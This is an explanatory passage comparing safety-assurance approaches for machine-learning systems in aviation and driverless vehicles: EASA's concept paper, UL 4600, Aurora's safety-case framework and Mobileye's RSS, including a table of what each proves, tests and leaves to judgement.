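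The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has written separate guidance for machine learning. Its 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist people or work with them. The agency asks developers to define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the training data cover them, and put a limit on how much worse the network may do on new data. It treats formal methods as one possible way to check that small changes to an input don't cause large changes in the output.

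Under UL 4600, a maker can present a well-organised case with thin evidence, and it takes a good assessor to notice. The aviation guidance is more specific about the evidence for each network, but a limit on errors with new data holds only if the new data resemble the old. That assumption is harder to defend for a machine on a pavement than for an aircraft at 10,000 metres.

### Aurora and Mobileye

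Aurora, an American developer of driverless lorries, has published the framework of its safety case. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The claims supporting it are that the vehicles are proficient in normal driving, fail-safe when something breaks, continuously improving, and resilient to misuse and unavoidable events, and that the company is trustworthy. Much of the evidence for these claims is private. Mobileye has published RSS and a plan for testing the sensors separately.

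| | Aurora's framework | Mobileye with RSS |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | The published framework doesn't depend on a mathematical proof | A car that follows the rules won't cause a crash, if it perceives the road correctly |
| Tested | Driving skill, responses to faults, and performance in service | How often the sensing systems make dangerous errors |
| Left to judgement | What counts as acceptably safe, and whether the claims cover everything | How hard other cars may brake, what counts as blame, and whether the sensing systems fail independently |

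Aurora's framework is much broader than Mobileye's RSS. For example, it needs an argument about technicians who skip inspections, which RSS doesn't cover. But outsiders can check Mobileye's reasoning line by line, as several research groups have, and they can't check the evidence that Aurora keeps private.

A proof like Mobileye's could support the claim that a lorry is proficient in normal driving, and brake and sensor tests could support the proof's assumptions. The lorry's braking rate would need particular care, because it also depends on the load and on the brakes of a trailer that may belong to somebody else.
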